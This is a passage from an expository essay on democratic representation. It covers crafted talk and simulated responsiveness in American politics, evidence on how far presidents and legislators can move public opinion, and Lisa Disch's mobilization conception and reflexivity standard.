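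In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Jacobs and Shapiro argue that American politicians mostly craft their words to change public opinion, rather than slavishly following the polls as journalists often complain. They think politicians usually settle on a policy first and then use polls and focus groups to find the words, symbols and arguments to sell it, a practice they call crafted talk. The aim is simulated responsiveness, the appearance of doing what the public wants. Jacobs and Shapiro cite the Republican pollster Frank Luntz and Bill Clinton's pollster Dick Morris as admitting that politicians "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

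Politicians who use crafted talk usually repeat a message that draws attention to something people already believe, so that people judge a policy by that belief, rather than trying to convince them of the policy's merits. Political scientists call this priming. For example, many Americans were already uneasy about government, so Republicans attacked "big government" to bring that unease to mind.

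### When the incentive is strongest

Politicians want to enact the policies they favour and to win re-election. One theory predicts that competition for the median voter will make them follow majority opinion, and another that they will shirk, pursuing their own goals and those of their supporters. Jacobs and Shapiro think shirking became more common after the mid-1970s. The parties in Congress grew further apart, and individual members became more independent of their leaders. A moderate position might please most voters but alienate the activists and donors a member needs to win the primary.

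Jacobs and Shapiro find that politicians respond to majority opinion mainly when a presidential election is near and ordinary voters are paying attention. This fits Mansbridge's account of anticipatory representation.

Jacobs and Shapiro open with Clinton's impeachment. In 1998 and early 1999 about two-thirds of Americans opposed removing him, and about as many favoured a formal censure instead. The House impeached him anyway, and neither chamber allowed a vote on censure. Moderate Republicans who opposed impeachment risked a primary challenge and the loss of donations. Republicans said openly that they were ignoring the polls, which Jacobs and Shapiro think politicians normally try to hide.

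### Clinton's health plan and Gingrich's Congress

Most of the evidence comes from two detailed cases. The first is Clinton's attempt to reform American health insurance in 1993–94. Jacobs and Shapiro conclude that ideology, personal preference and the demands of political allies shaped the policy, while the White House and party leaders in Congress used polls to decide how to present it.

The presentation failed, and support for the plan fell by roughly 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer. To explain this, Jacobs and Shapiro analysed nearly two decades of press coverage of health care, beginning in the mid-1970s. They found that the amount and content of coverage followed the debates among officials in Washington, including their growing polarization. Reporters had good reason to write about conflict and strategy, because politicians were fighting and staging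 their appearances, but the coverage also magnified the conflict. People who had thought about what reform would do for the country began to worry about how it would affect them personally.

Opponents of a big reform have an easier job than its supporters, because they only need to make people uncertain. The press helps them by reporting disagreement. So, according to Jacobs and Shapiro, crafted talk works better against new policies than for them, and politicians who overestimate its power take on policies they can't persuade the public to support.

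The second case is the Congress that Newt Gingrich led as Speaker of the House from 1995. Republicans proposed large cuts to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to pay for a tax cut. They too relied on crafted talk and overreached. Their opponents and the press answered with competing messages, and most people's attachment to Medicare was too stable for a short campaign to change.

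The politicians in the two cases came from different parties and branches of government, so the similarity between the cases makes it harder to blame Clinton's failure on his own mistakes. But we can't tell from two famous failures how common crafted talk is or how often it succeeds. They are good evidence that politicians try to shape opinion, and if anything they suggest that doing so is hard.

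### Did responsiveness decline?

Jacobs and Shapiro also counted how often policy matched opinion. According to the Minnesota Daily article *Study shows Clinton ignored public will*, they examined polls on welfare, crime, social security and health care, and interviewed more than 100 people who had advised or worked in the executive and legislative branches. They found 38 cases in Clinton's first two years in which the public wanted policy to change. The government did what the public wanted in 14 of them (37%), compared with 67% in Ronald Reagan's second term.

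The study compared each decision with majority opinion beforehand, so it doesn't count politicians as responsive when they changed opinion after the decision. But all 38 cases required the government to act, and American institutions make action easy to block. A president who tries to do what the public wants and loses in Congress gets the same score as one who never tries. The mix of issues may also have been harder under Clinton than under Reagan. Some political scientists dispute that responsiveness declined, and these figures alone can't settle the question.

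Whether a policy outcome counts as matching public opinion can also depend on the date of the poll. The defeat of Clinton's health plan went against majority opinion as it stood in September 1993 but agreed with it by the following summer.

### Is crafted talk manipulation?

Jacobs and Shapiro describe crafted talk as manipulation, which they define, following the political scientist John Zaller, as moving people to hold opinions they would not hold "if aware of the best available information and analysis". This standard resembles Mansbridge's, but it concerns the opinions people would hold if informed, rather than their interests. It can therefore be applied without settling whether a household's interest lies in $300 or an evening bus.

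But we can't tell what informed people would think from the fact that a politician tested phrases in a focus group. If a fully informed district would have supported the tax bill, then by Zaller's definition the legislator's poll-tested phrase did not manipulate anyone, however cynically she chose it.

The definition is also hard to apply to the health plan. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich, who reviewed the book in *Guise and Pols* for The American Prospect, thinks support fell partly because people learned about the plan's drawbacks and partly for the political and media reasons Jacobs and Shapiro describe. If so, some of the 20-point fall brought people closer to the opinion they would have held with better information. The rest may have come from unfounded fears that the plan's opponents encouraged. Nobody has separated the two, so we can't say how much of the change was manipulation,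 or even which side did more of it.

### Somin's objection

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who studies political ignorance, accepts that politicians follow opinion less slavishly than most people think. But in *Do politicians pander?* (Somin, 2000), he argues that the book's own cases show opinion constraining politicians more than Jacobs and Shapiro admit. A good deal of evidence supports him. Clinton lost his health plan after the public turned against it. After the Democrats lost heavily in the 1994 election, he moved towards the centre of public opinion, especially on welfare and the budget. The Claremont Review of Books, drawing on a later chapter of the book, calls this a "major qualification" to Jacobs and Shapiro's argument.

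Jacobs and Shapiro could answer that public opinion limited what Clinton could do but did not guide what he proposed. That distinction is real, but the impeachment case shows how weak the limit can be. Republicans lost House seats in 1998 and pursued impeachment anyway. Jacobs and Shapiro attribute Clinton's survival to the constitutional rule that removing a president requires two-thirds of the Senate.

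Still, a politician who expects to fail may never propose an unpopular policy, and case studies of actual proposals will miss this constraint. Somin seems right about the cases, and his point is largely compatible with the account of crafted talk, because politicians who could safely ignore opinion would have little reason to spend money on changing it.

He also argues that politicians can ignore the public mainly because most voters know little about policy. Jacobs and Shapiro say that politicians obscure their own positions and distort their opponents', so politicians cause some of this ignorance. But most people would probably not have learned the details of Clinton's plan even if everyone had described it honestly.

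Finally, Somin warns that the public's wishes often contradict one another, so politicians may be unable to follow them all. This objection applies more to government by opinion poll than to what Jacobs and Shapiro recommend. They want politicians to generally follow strong, sustained preferences, and they accept exceptions such as Richard Nixon's opening to China.

### What presidents did with private polls

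Druckman and Jacobs, in *Who Governs?* (2015), looked for crafted talk inside the White House. They studied the private polls of Lyndon Johnson, Nixon and Reagan, and confidential memos since made public. They chose these presidents because the records were available, so the evidence stops in 1989. Asked about later presidents, they said they would expect crafted talk from Barack Obama's White House too, but had no access to its records (interview remarks reprinted by MinnPost, 2015).

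Reagan used polls to appeal to voters through his personality and to draw their attention to policies they already liked, while he pursued others that favoured organized conservatives and the wealthy. He didn't have to persuade voters to want those other policies, because they could keep their opinions about taxes and still re-elect him for his personality. The principal–agent model has trouble explaining this, even if the president has no influence on voters' preferences, because it assumes that voters will act on those preferences at the polls.

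But presidents could not move opinion as they wished. Reagan had to reverse himself when polls showed a backlash against his proposal to make Social Security, the public pension scheme, voluntary. Druckman and Jacobs think Johnson's overconfidence that he could change people's minds helped lead him into disaster in Vietnam. These failures support Somin's view that public opinion constrains politicians, though the memos support Jacobs and Shapiro's account of what presidents were trying to do.

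In *Polling to Govern*, a study of six administrations from Nixon's to Clinton's, Diane Heith similarly finds that White House polls strongly influenced what presidents said and how they reacted to events, but influenced their decisions less than observers often claim.

### What happens when someone offers legislators the data?

If politicians want to follow opinion, they should be glad to learn what it is. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tested this with 2,346 state legislators. An earlier version of the study, in Kalla (2018), *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, explains how the first of their two experiments worked:

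1. The researchers used a large national survey to estimate opinion in each legislator's district on eight issues, including abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers.
2. They built a website and invited each legislator to log in, by email and by telephone.
3. They randomly chose which legislators would see figures for their own district and which would see only figures for a large region of the country, as a placebo.
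4. At least two weeks later, an academic with no visible link to the project asked legislators to estimate their constituents' support for each policy.

Only 11% of legislators logged in during the first experiment, and only 2.3% did in the second. Those who saw their district's figures were no better at estimating opinion. In the first experiment, their estimates were off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with 16 for those who saw regional figures and 18 for those who saw none.

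The result on accuracy is weak. In the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is it accurate to say, "Politicians Don't Actually Care What Voters Want"?*, the economist Jonathan Weinstein points out that only 55 legislators completed every stage. Kalla and Porter reply that they could still have detected an improvement of 7 points. But Kalla calculates that the data are compatible with an improvement of 6 points, which would remove a third of the error. Kalla also describes an earlier New Mexico experiment in which legislators who received survey results on a tax rebate voted more in line with their constituents.

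The low number of logins is more informative, and it counts against both pandering and crafted talk. As Kalla notes, a legislator who wants to change her constituents' minds also needs to know what they think, so she too has reason to look at free polling. Some legislators may just have ignored an email from a stranger, and others may believe they already know their districts. Pereira, in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, finds that Swedish members of parliament tend to project their own preferences onto voters and to hear disproportionately from privileged ones. Such politicians can be unresponsive without any strategy, though this explanation is much less plausible for presidents with private pollsters.

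*Who Leads?*, which uses social media data, finds that members of Congress follow the public's choice of topics more than they lead it. When Republican supporters increased their attention to an issue by 10 points, members of both parties increased theirs by about 3 points. The effect in the other direction was only about 1 point. This finding is compatible with crafted talk, since a politician can take up a subject because voters care about it without adopting their views on it.

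### A loss for democracy?

Jacobs and Shapiro consider this a loss for democracy, because they think government should generally follow what the public wants. They even propose a right to debate politics without facing "poll-honed campaigns". The Claremont Review of Books asks how anyone could enforce such a right without severe limits on what elected officials may say.

Yankelovich accepts most of their evidence but rejects this verdict, for reasons close to constructivism. In The American Prospect, he argues that voters know their own values but usually don't know how these apply to a particular policy. Political leaders have to work out the choices, so the public often has no finished preference for them to follow or betray. Disch makes a related point in a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, saying that "we want control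 over our representatives and we want creativity from them". In *Making Constituencies*, she argues that manipulation is a less serious threat to American democracy than many scholars believe.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to measure politicians against. Jacobs and Shapiro also think that people's values are stable and their views of specific proposals are not. But they believe the public gave politicians some specific instructions on health care, such as to pay for insurance through employers. A constructivist would reply that politicians had narrowed what the public could tell pollsters it wanted before anyone measured whether they were responding to it. Jacobs and Shapiro themselves report that pollsters rarely asked about a single public insurer, because Congress would never have passed one.

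This argument is much weaker for impeachment, because about two-thirds of Americans held the same opinion for months while Republicans campaigned to change it. It is reasonable to hold politicians to an opinion that lasts through a determined effort to change it, wherever that opinion came from.

Constructivists also have their own reason to object to simulated responsiveness. They accept that a politician may try to change what people want, as long as people can answer back. But someone who believes a policy simply carries out her wishes has little reason to look for an attempt to change them, so she is less likely to answer it.

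## How far can leaders move public opinion?

Clinton failed to sell his health plan and Reagan had to retreat on Social Security, but those could be unlucky cases. Researchers have looked for a more general answer by comparing polls before and after presidents' appeals, interviewing the same voters several times, and running experiments in which some voters hear from a politician and others don't.

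### Presidents who appeal to the public

The political scientist George Edwards, in *On Deaf Ears* (2003), used hundreds of polls from recent presidencies to check whether public opinion moved towards a president's position after he campaigned for it. He found that it usually didn't. According to *Clinton and Health Care* (2012), a post about the book on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, Edwards examined Reagan and Clinton closely as hard cases for his argument, because both were known as effective communicators and easily won re-election.

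Edwards (2020), in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership*, reports that pluralities and often majorities opposed most of the two presidents' initiatives, and that opinion typically moved away from their positions after they argued for them. Reagan repeatedly asked Americans to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and consistently failed to persuade them. He complained in his memoirs that many people didn't know where Nicaragua was. In a passage that History News Network quotes, Edwards adds that support for spending on health care, welfare and education rose during Reagan's presidency, although he opposed such spending. Support for higher defence spending, which Reagan favoured, was lower when he left office than when he took office.

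We can't tell from the fall in support for higher defence spending whether Reagan's speeches had any effect. Suppose a voter wants the government to spend $300 billion on defence when it spends $250 billion. She tells a pollster that it should spend more. If the president then raises spending to $320 billion, she says it should spend less, though she hasn't changed her mind. She would give the same answer if his speeches had persuaded her to want $310 billion. Edwards himself thinks a moderate public tends to get more conservative policies than it wants from Republican presidents and more liberal ones from Democrats. Reagan's failure to persuade the public over the Contras is better evidence.

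Comparing polls from before and after a speech also doesn't show what would have happened without it. Kevin Drum, a journalist quoted in The Dish's *Is The President's Bully Pulpit Overrated?* (2012), argues that support for Clinton's health plan might have fallen by 30 points instead of 20 if he had stayed silent while his opponents campaigned. The polls can also be hard to compare. Pew Research Center cites one poll in which the public divided about equally between a Clinton plan and the Republican alternative, and a later one, sponsored by a different group of news organizations, in which 39% supported Clinton's plan, 19% the Republicans' and 39% neither. Clinton's plan led by 20 points in the later poll, but it may have had no more supporters than before.

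If presidents could reliably persuade the public, at least the best communicators should have some clear successes. Lawyers, Guns and Money mentions only two cases in which support for a president's initiative rose after his speeches: Reagan's bombing of Libya and the first President Bush's Gulf War. But people often rally behind a president during military action, whatever he says about it. Speeches can also raise a president's approval rating, which is different from persuading people to adopt his policies. Gallup found that Reagan's approval rating rose from 40% to 46% after his televised address on the Iran–Contra scandal in March 1987.

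### Publicizing what is already popular

A president's speech can influence policy without changing public opinion. Brandice Canes-Wrone, in *Who Leads Whom?* (2005), studied presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that their appeals to the public put pressure on Congress and shifted policy towards majority opinion. She said in a Princeton Weekly Bulletin interview, *Public opinion plays shifting role in presidential policy decisions* (2006), that appeals work best when the public already wants a policy and Congress doesn't. Her examples are Reagan's tax cuts and Clinton's budget fights with Congress in 1995 and 1996.

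If presidents mainly publicize policies that people already like, that may help explain their reputation for persuasion. An observer who sees a speech, then a popular policy, then a law may conclude that the speech made the policy popular, when it was already popular before the speech.

Canes-Wrone makes an exception for foreign policy. When Clinton argued for sending troops to Bosnia, few Americans had firm views about the country, and few interest groups were offering a different account. Canes-Wrone thinks presidents can lead opinion in such cases, at least until other information reaches people. Reagan's failure to win public support for Contra aid in Nicaragua suggests that public ignorance isn't enough. Members of Congress fought over the aid for years, so Americans who paid attention heard more than the president's side.

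### Which comes first, the politician or the policy?

National polls can't show whether particular voters choose politicians who agree with them or come to agree with politicians they have chosen. Gabriel Lenz tried to distinguish the two using repeated interviews with the same people.

Ann likes the legislator with the tax bill but opposes the bill, while Ben likes the bill but not the legislator. The legislator spends a year making the bill the main issue in the district. If voters choose politicians by their policies, Ann should turn against the legislator and Ben should come to support her. If voters follow politicians, Ann should come to support the bill and Ben should turn against it. Either way, a poll at the end of the year would find that the legislator's supporters agree with her, so a researcher needs to know what Ann and Ben thought at the beginning to tell which happened.

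In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz compared people's views before and after campaigns, wars, disasters and economic upheavals in several countries. He found that voters judge politicians partly on performance, but rarely switch to the politician whose policies they prefer, even when an issue becomes prominent. More often they pick a politician first and then adopt that politician's views. In *Do Quebeckers Follow the Leader?*, Gelineau tested this with a panel of more than 50,000 people in Quebec, interviewed in 2012 and 2014, and also found that party preferences affect people's positions on policy.

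Lenz's result is hard to reconcile with the principal–agent model, in which voters' preferences come first. But voters can adopt a politician's position only if they know what it is. In a YouGov article about the 2012 presidential election, Lenz reported that only about 60% of respondents knew that Obama and the Democrats favoured more pro-choice abortion policies than Romney and the Republicans.

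Repeated interviews also can't show why people adopt a leader's position. Alan Abramowitz found that viewers of the 1976 debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford tended to adopt their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance. Broockman and Butler (2017) point out in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* that Carter's supporters may have found his arguments convincing, or they may just have learned his position and trusted his judgment.

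### Letters from legislators

Broockman and Butler persuaded eight Democratic state legislators in one Midwestern state to let them randomly vary the letters that constituents received. They first surveyed voters on several issues, including marijuana, the minimum wage and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. The letters covered only positions that the recipient hadn't already agreed with. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers telephoned the voters for what seemed to be an unrelated survey.

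The first experiment involved one legislator and 1,146 voters. Half the voters received a letter giving his position on an issue with a short argument for it, and half received nothing. Interviewers reached 395 of them again. Those assigned to receive a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on that issue. If letters worked equally well for the legislator with the tax bill, sending them to the 60% of her district who don't yet support the bill would raise its support by about 4 points. She would need roughly four times that effect to get from 40% to 55%.

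The second experiment, with seven other legislators and more than 1,000 voters, tested whether arguments mattered. Some voters received a letter with no policy position. Others received a bare statement, for example that the legislator supported a state pension plan and that it would help many residents. A third group received a letter that added reasons, such as the success of the existing plan for government workers and the number of Americans with no retirement savings.

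Broockman and Butler scored disagreement as 0, uncertainty as 0.5 and agreement as 1. The bare statement moved opinion 0.04 towards the legislator's position on this scale. The longer argument moved it 0.02, which they couldn't distinguish from zero or from the effect of the bare statement. They therefore detected no added effect from the reasons, possibly because some recipients didn't read them.

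Voters who had disagreed with a position also didn't think worse of the legislator for stating it. In the second experiment, the researchers could rule out a fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Legislators who expect to lose votes whenever they contradict their constituents may therefore have more freedom than they think, at least when they do it on one issue in one letter. The participating legislators were surprised that they had changed people's opinions.

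Only 20% of the second experiment's control group had heard of their legislator, and nobody sent voters a reply from the other side. The results also don't show whether the change lasted longer than a week.

### Campaigns before an election

Changing someone's opinion about pensions is easier than getting them to vote for a different candidate. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 earlier field experiments on campaign mail, telephone calls, advertising and doorstep conversations, then added nine studies of their own. The earlier experiments compared people whom a campaign contacted with similar people whom it didn't, and gave these average effects on support for the campaign's side:

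| Election and timing | Average effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

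Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election wins over about one voter in 800. They describe the effects of early contact and of contact in primaries as clearly positive, but both confidence intervals include zero. The evidence of an effect is stronger for ballot measures, where people vote directly on a policy.

Kalla and Broockman's own studies used doorstep conversations, which they expected to be especially persuasive. In most of the studies, canvassers talked to some randomly chosen voters about an election and to others about an unrelated topic. In Ohio in late August and early September 2016, the conversations about the election increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 percentage points. The effect had disappeared by election day, and the same programme had no detectable effect on the Senate race when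 it ran closer to the election.

Incompetent canvassing is an unlikely explanation, because the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. It also seems to have done better in the 2016 presidential race after early experiments identified which voters were persuadable. In one state, this targeting produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, according to a later summary by Kalla and Broockman. They are cautious about generalizing, because the follow-up studies weren't randomized and few campaigns have the resources to copy them.

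### Why the results differ

Butler expected more prominent politicians, such as the president, to have larger effects (Washington University in St. Louis, *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows*, 2014). Edwards's evidence seems to contradict him, but the two methods measure different things. Someone may first learn an obscure legislator's position from a letter, while most people who care about a president's position already know it.

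A president also can't make people listen. Edwards told WNYC Studios that many Americans didn't tune in to Franklin Roosevelt's fireside chats, his famous radio talks. Comparing polls could also miss a real effect, even one as large as that in Broockman and Butler's first experiment, because two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ by 4 points by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for opinion typically moving away from the president's position across many polls.

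Competition matters at least as much. No opponent rebutted the letters, and Clinton's account of Bosnia met little organized opposition. In a general election, voters hear both sides for months and can rely on party labels. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then people have already taken in most of the information they care to keep, so one more conversation has little effect. This also explains why early persuasion fades as the election approaches.

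National averages can also hide changes of opinion. If a president's speech persuades nine supporters in a group of 100 people and turns nine opponents against his policy, eighteen people have changed their minds but a poll shows no change. Something similar happened to George W. Bush's approval rating when he argued for war with Iraq. An analysis published by LSE estimated that his position won him the approval of about 6% of Democrats and lost him the approval of about 4% of Republicans. These figures measure approval of Bush, not support for the war. But Lenz's findings give reason to expect politicians to influence their own supporters more than other people. Broockman and Butler found no clear difference between voters who approved of Obama and those who disapproved, though their letters didn't mention a party.

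This matters for constructivism because a representative's constituency can be only part of the electorate. A president who fails to change national opinion may still shape what his own supporters want.

### Manufactured consent

The circularity objection to Saward's test works only if claimants have enough influence to decide whether people accept them. In a contested general election they usually don't, at least through campaign contact. If it takes 800 contacts to win one extra vote, the winner's canvassers are unlikely to have produced the victory.

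That is less reassuring for the farmers who hear only one radio host, because none of these experiments followed people who had listened to one side for ten years. The largest effects tend to appear where opposition is weak or voters have no party label, so competition is probably one reason the effects are small in contested elections. We shouldn't use those small effects to argue that competition is unnecessary. This supports Saward's view that acceptance counts for more in an open setting.

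Some voters who received the letters adopted their legislator's position even though she gave them almost no reason for it. She didn't deceive them, but she didn't educate them in Mansbridge's sense either. They may have sensibly judged that she knew more about pensions than they did. If so, they agreed because they trusted her, and she can't cite their agreement as independent evidence that the plan is good. Broockman and Butler conclude that democracy can work by "distributing politicians' policy judgments to citizens", whereas theorists usually expect politicians to take up citizens' judgments.

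### If persuasion is weak, what do representatives form?

Weak persuasion is also a problem for constructivists. If a president campaigns for a year and people still want roughly what they wanted before, it is hard to maintain that he helped form their preferences. On a familiar issue such as Medicare, a poll taken before the campaign may be a usable standard for judging him. The principal–agent model, though wrong in theory, would then be accurate enough for practical use.

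Constructivists can reply that representatives mostly form groups and choose which conflicts people engage in, rather than changing individuals' minds. Disch's mobilization conception fits this reply, since it holds that representing people means calling them into political action. On this view, counting the people who changed their minds after a speech misses most of what representatives do.

Evidence on party labels gives this reply some support. In North Carolina in 2016, Kalla and Broockman's canvassers left leaflets about two races at the end of their conversations. The leaflets increased support for the organization's candidate by roughly 9 points in a state supreme court race without party labels. In the governor's race, which had party labels, the estimated increase was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. The first estimate is also imprecise, but it fits the pattern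 that people are easier to persuade when they can't rely on a party. Their resistance to canvassers may therefore come partly from party attachments that earlier politicians helped create.

Voters who follow a party label may just be using it as a summary of what they already believe. Kalla and Broockman note that Americans' party loyalties now match their views on issues so closely that most can vote by party and make the same choice they would have made by studying the candidates. Lenz's interviews suggest that people also adjust their views to fit the politicians they support. Both probably happen, but an experiment that randomly assigns a party label can't measure how much each contributed to loyalties that took decades to form.

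Leaders may be able to choose what the public argues about even when they can't change its opinions. A writer at Mother Jones argues that nobody was talking about invading Iraq until Bush began promoting the idea in 2002. Edwards says Bush made little headway in persuading the public to support the war. Even so, Americans were now arguing about whether to invade. PolicyEd's *How Much Can Leaders Shape or Lead Mass Opinion?* (2023) similarly argues that leaders can't change people's views of everyday concerns but can change how important those concerns seem.

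But most politicians can't choose the subject as easily as a president preparing for war. Edwards finds that even presidents struggle to hold the public's attention, because they must handle many issues at once and compete with Congress and the media. The social media study discussed earlier also found that members of Congress followed the public's choice of topics more than they led it. So constructivists need separate evidence that leaders control the agenda, and can't infer it from leaders' failure to control opinion. The writer at Mother Jones admits that he can't prove presidents have as much long-term influence as he thinks.

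The reply seems to look in the right place, but it concedes part of the original claim, because a leader who gets the country to argue about Iraq doesn't thereby determine what anyone thinks of the war. Representatives have the best chance of forming preferences when people have no settled view and few rivals offer them one. On older, more familiar questions, representatives have more power over which preferences count than over the preferences themselves. A voter may want a single public health insurer through every campaign, but if no party proposes one, she never gets to vote on it, even if nobody deceives her or changes her mind.

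## What is the reflexivity standard, and what does it require?

Lisa Disch's standard, reflexivity, concerns how far a whole system of representation draws out objections to what representatives say and do, and how far it takes them up. It covers the complaints of people whom politicians have persuaded, as well as those of a voter who never gets to vote for a single public health insurer. Researchers would miss that voter's complaint if they only measured persuasion. Disch (2011) developed the standard in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* to address a problem that she thinks political scientists largely made for themselves.

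### The dilemma of democratic competence

What people seem to want can depend on how a survey question is worded. In American surveys from the mid-1980s, 20–25% of people said the government spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". A government following public opinion would act very differently depending on which figure it used.

Discussing these figures in 2003, Larry Bartels argued that people have political attitudes, but that these are often too incomplete to guide a government. Other scholars infer that citizens are unfit for their role, or that politicians can manipulate them at will. This is the dilemma of democratic competence, which Disch blames on the expectation of responsiveness.

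In *Reprezentace je narativ, nikoliv fakt*, an interview in a Czech philosophy journal (Disch, Broučková and Bíba, 2025), Disch criticises the usual model for requiring voters' preferences to come from them alone, which makes copying someone else's look like cheating. People copy from one another in every other part of life. Few voters could write an essay on health policy, but they can vote sensibly by following a party or a public figure they respect. The voters who moved towards their legislator's position after reading a bare statement of it may have been doing this.

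Whether copying is sensible depends on whom people copy. A voter who follows the nurses' union on hospital funding learns from people who know about hospitals, while the farmers in the earlier example copy a radio host who profits from their anger. Disch's argument shows that copying a preference doesn't make it defective, but it doesn't show that the source is reliable, so she still needs some way for people to find out when their source is wrong.

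*Realism for Democrats* (Disch 2018) criticizes another response to the research on voters. *Democracy for Realists* (Achen and Bartels 2016) argues that people vote mainly out of loyalty to their social groups, and that we should therefore expect less of democracy. Disch replies that this replaces one "folk" theory with another. It treats groups as the building blocks of society, the habit Brubaker warned against, and so it too assumes that something is already formed before politics begins, in this case groups.

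### What happens when people hear both sides?

Disch credits the political psychologist James Druckman, a former colleague at the University of Minnesota, with much of her understanding of how people form preferences. He studied frames, which are descriptions that make some features of a choice stand out.

The classic demonstration comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981. They told people that a disease would kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Others read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

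Many researchers took such results as evidence that people's preferences are arbitrary. Druckman pointed out in *Political Preference Formation* (2004) that participants usually read one frame and then answer alone, whereas in politics opponents describe the same choice differently and people talk about it. So he gave participants several problems of this kind, including the disease problem, and varied what happened next:

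- Some read one frame and answered.
- Some also read the opposite frame.
- Some discussed the problem with people who had read the same frame.
- Some discussed it with a mixed group, in which people had read different frames.

Reading a single frame shifted people's choices, as in earlier experiments. Reading the opposite frame as well removed most of the effect. Discussion among people who had read different frames also reduced it considerably, but discussion among people who had all read the same frame reduced it much less.

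Dennis Chong and Druckman later tested political arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked adults and students about two issues, a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's request to hold a rally. Before the experiment on urban growth, they found out which arguments people considered compelling. For example, people thought protecting open space was a strong argument for the plan, and higher housing prices a strong argument against it. They were less impressed by the argument that voters couldn't understand such a complicated plan. Participants then read different combinations of strong and weak arguments, from one side or both, with some arguments appearing more than once.

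A strong argument on its own moved opinion, and repeating it added little. Strong arguments on both sides roughly cancelled out. When people read a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, the strong one usually prevailed, even if they had read the weak one twice. Competition therefore changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it.

These experiments support Disch's view that citizens' competence depends partly on their surroundings, because the same citizens look gullible when they hear one message and much more sensible when they hear two. But a "strong" argument in this research is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is true or well reasoned, so a frightening falsehood could be very strong. The experimenters also made sure that participants read both sides, and they wrote the arguments themselves, so participants could not respond to an objection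 that the experimenters hadn't thought to include.

### Representation as mobilization

If people's preferences form while they listen to politicians, parties and campaigners, representing them can't consist of copying what they already want. On Disch's mobilization conception, representatives tell people what a conflict is about, who is on which side and why they should join in. She says in her interview with Democracy Paradox that a slogan such as "Medicare for All" gives very little guidance about policy. It does give voters a reason to think the election matters.

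Two of Disch's examples show how far representatives can go beyond existing demands. In the 1970s, few Americans worried about the lead in their petrol, but campaigners and officials raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. During the civil rights movement, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a group of young activists, set up freedom schools for black people in the South. According to Disch, sharecroppers had not necessarily demanded these schools, but they flocked to them once someone had proposed them.

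In *Seeing Like a Representative*, an interview with Gentile Fusillo (2022), Disch complains that many theorists want citizens to study politics before they take part in it. She thinks people more often learn because they are already in a conflict. Someone who has joined a campaign about lead has a reason to find out what lead does to children.

Disch thinks a movement can represent people without an official leader. The activists of Occupy Wall Street, who camped in New York's financial district in 2011 to protest against inequality, called their movement leaderless. She argues that they were representing people when they said "We are the 99%", because the phrase described a division in society and invited most people to take one side of it. Some members of the movement disagree, and think political forces can arise without anyone representing them. Disch says that the two views can never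 be reconciled and that she is "just intuitively committed" to hers.

She also says that the slogan was untrue, since people in rich countries were counting themselves among the world's poor. That seems harsh, because most people would have taken it to be about their own country, where 99% of the population is outside the richest 1%. But her remark shows that she judges a representative's description less by its accuracy than by what it leads people to do. She therefore needs some other way to criticize a description that mobilizes people for bad reasons.

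### The constituency paradox

In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, Disch observes that people find it disturbing that a claim to speak for a political group may have helped to create the group, whereas no one asks whether a novelist's character agreed to be invented. If the claim didn't originate in the group's demands, we can't judge it by checking whether it reflects them.

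Disch's constituency paradox is that democratic representation has to start from "constituencies and interests that can take shape only by its means". A campaigner for freedom schools has to say that sharecroppers need the schools, as though the demand already existed, to bring about the demand that would justify her speaking for them. If she waits for them to ask, they may never have the chance, but if she goes ahead, she speaks for people who have not asked for the schools.

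Disch expresses the same tension when she remarks that we want both control over our representatives and creativity from them. She doesn't think either wish is a mistake, so she doesn't resolve the paradox by giving one up. She moves the test to a later stage and asks what a constituency's members can do about a claim once someone has made it, since we can't ask whether the constituency authorized the first claim about it.

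### What does reflexivity ask for?

On Disch's definition, a process of representation is more democratic the more it does to mobilize objections, expressed or implicit, from the people represented. In practice, this requires three things. People must be able to contest the claims that representatives make about them. Somebody must look for objections, including those that nobody has voiced. And institutions must consider objections where they could still change a decision, and respond to them.

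Saward treats reflexivity as one of several conditions for a constituency's acceptance to count, while Disch makes it the measure of legitimacy. By her standard, a constituency's enthusiasm counts for little if the system never gave anyone a good opportunity to disagree.

Disch applies the standard to the system because no single speaker can meet it. Even an honest legislator is unlikely to see what is wrong with her own argument. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to present the prosecution's case if a prosecutor is in court. Many sources also influence voters at once, so researchers can seldom trace a preference to one politician. Pitkin had already written that representation lies in the overall structure and working of the system, not in any one participant's actions. Disch sees this as a constructivist side of Pitkin. She tells Gentile Fusillo that in Pitkin's account representatives and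 the represented form each other over time.

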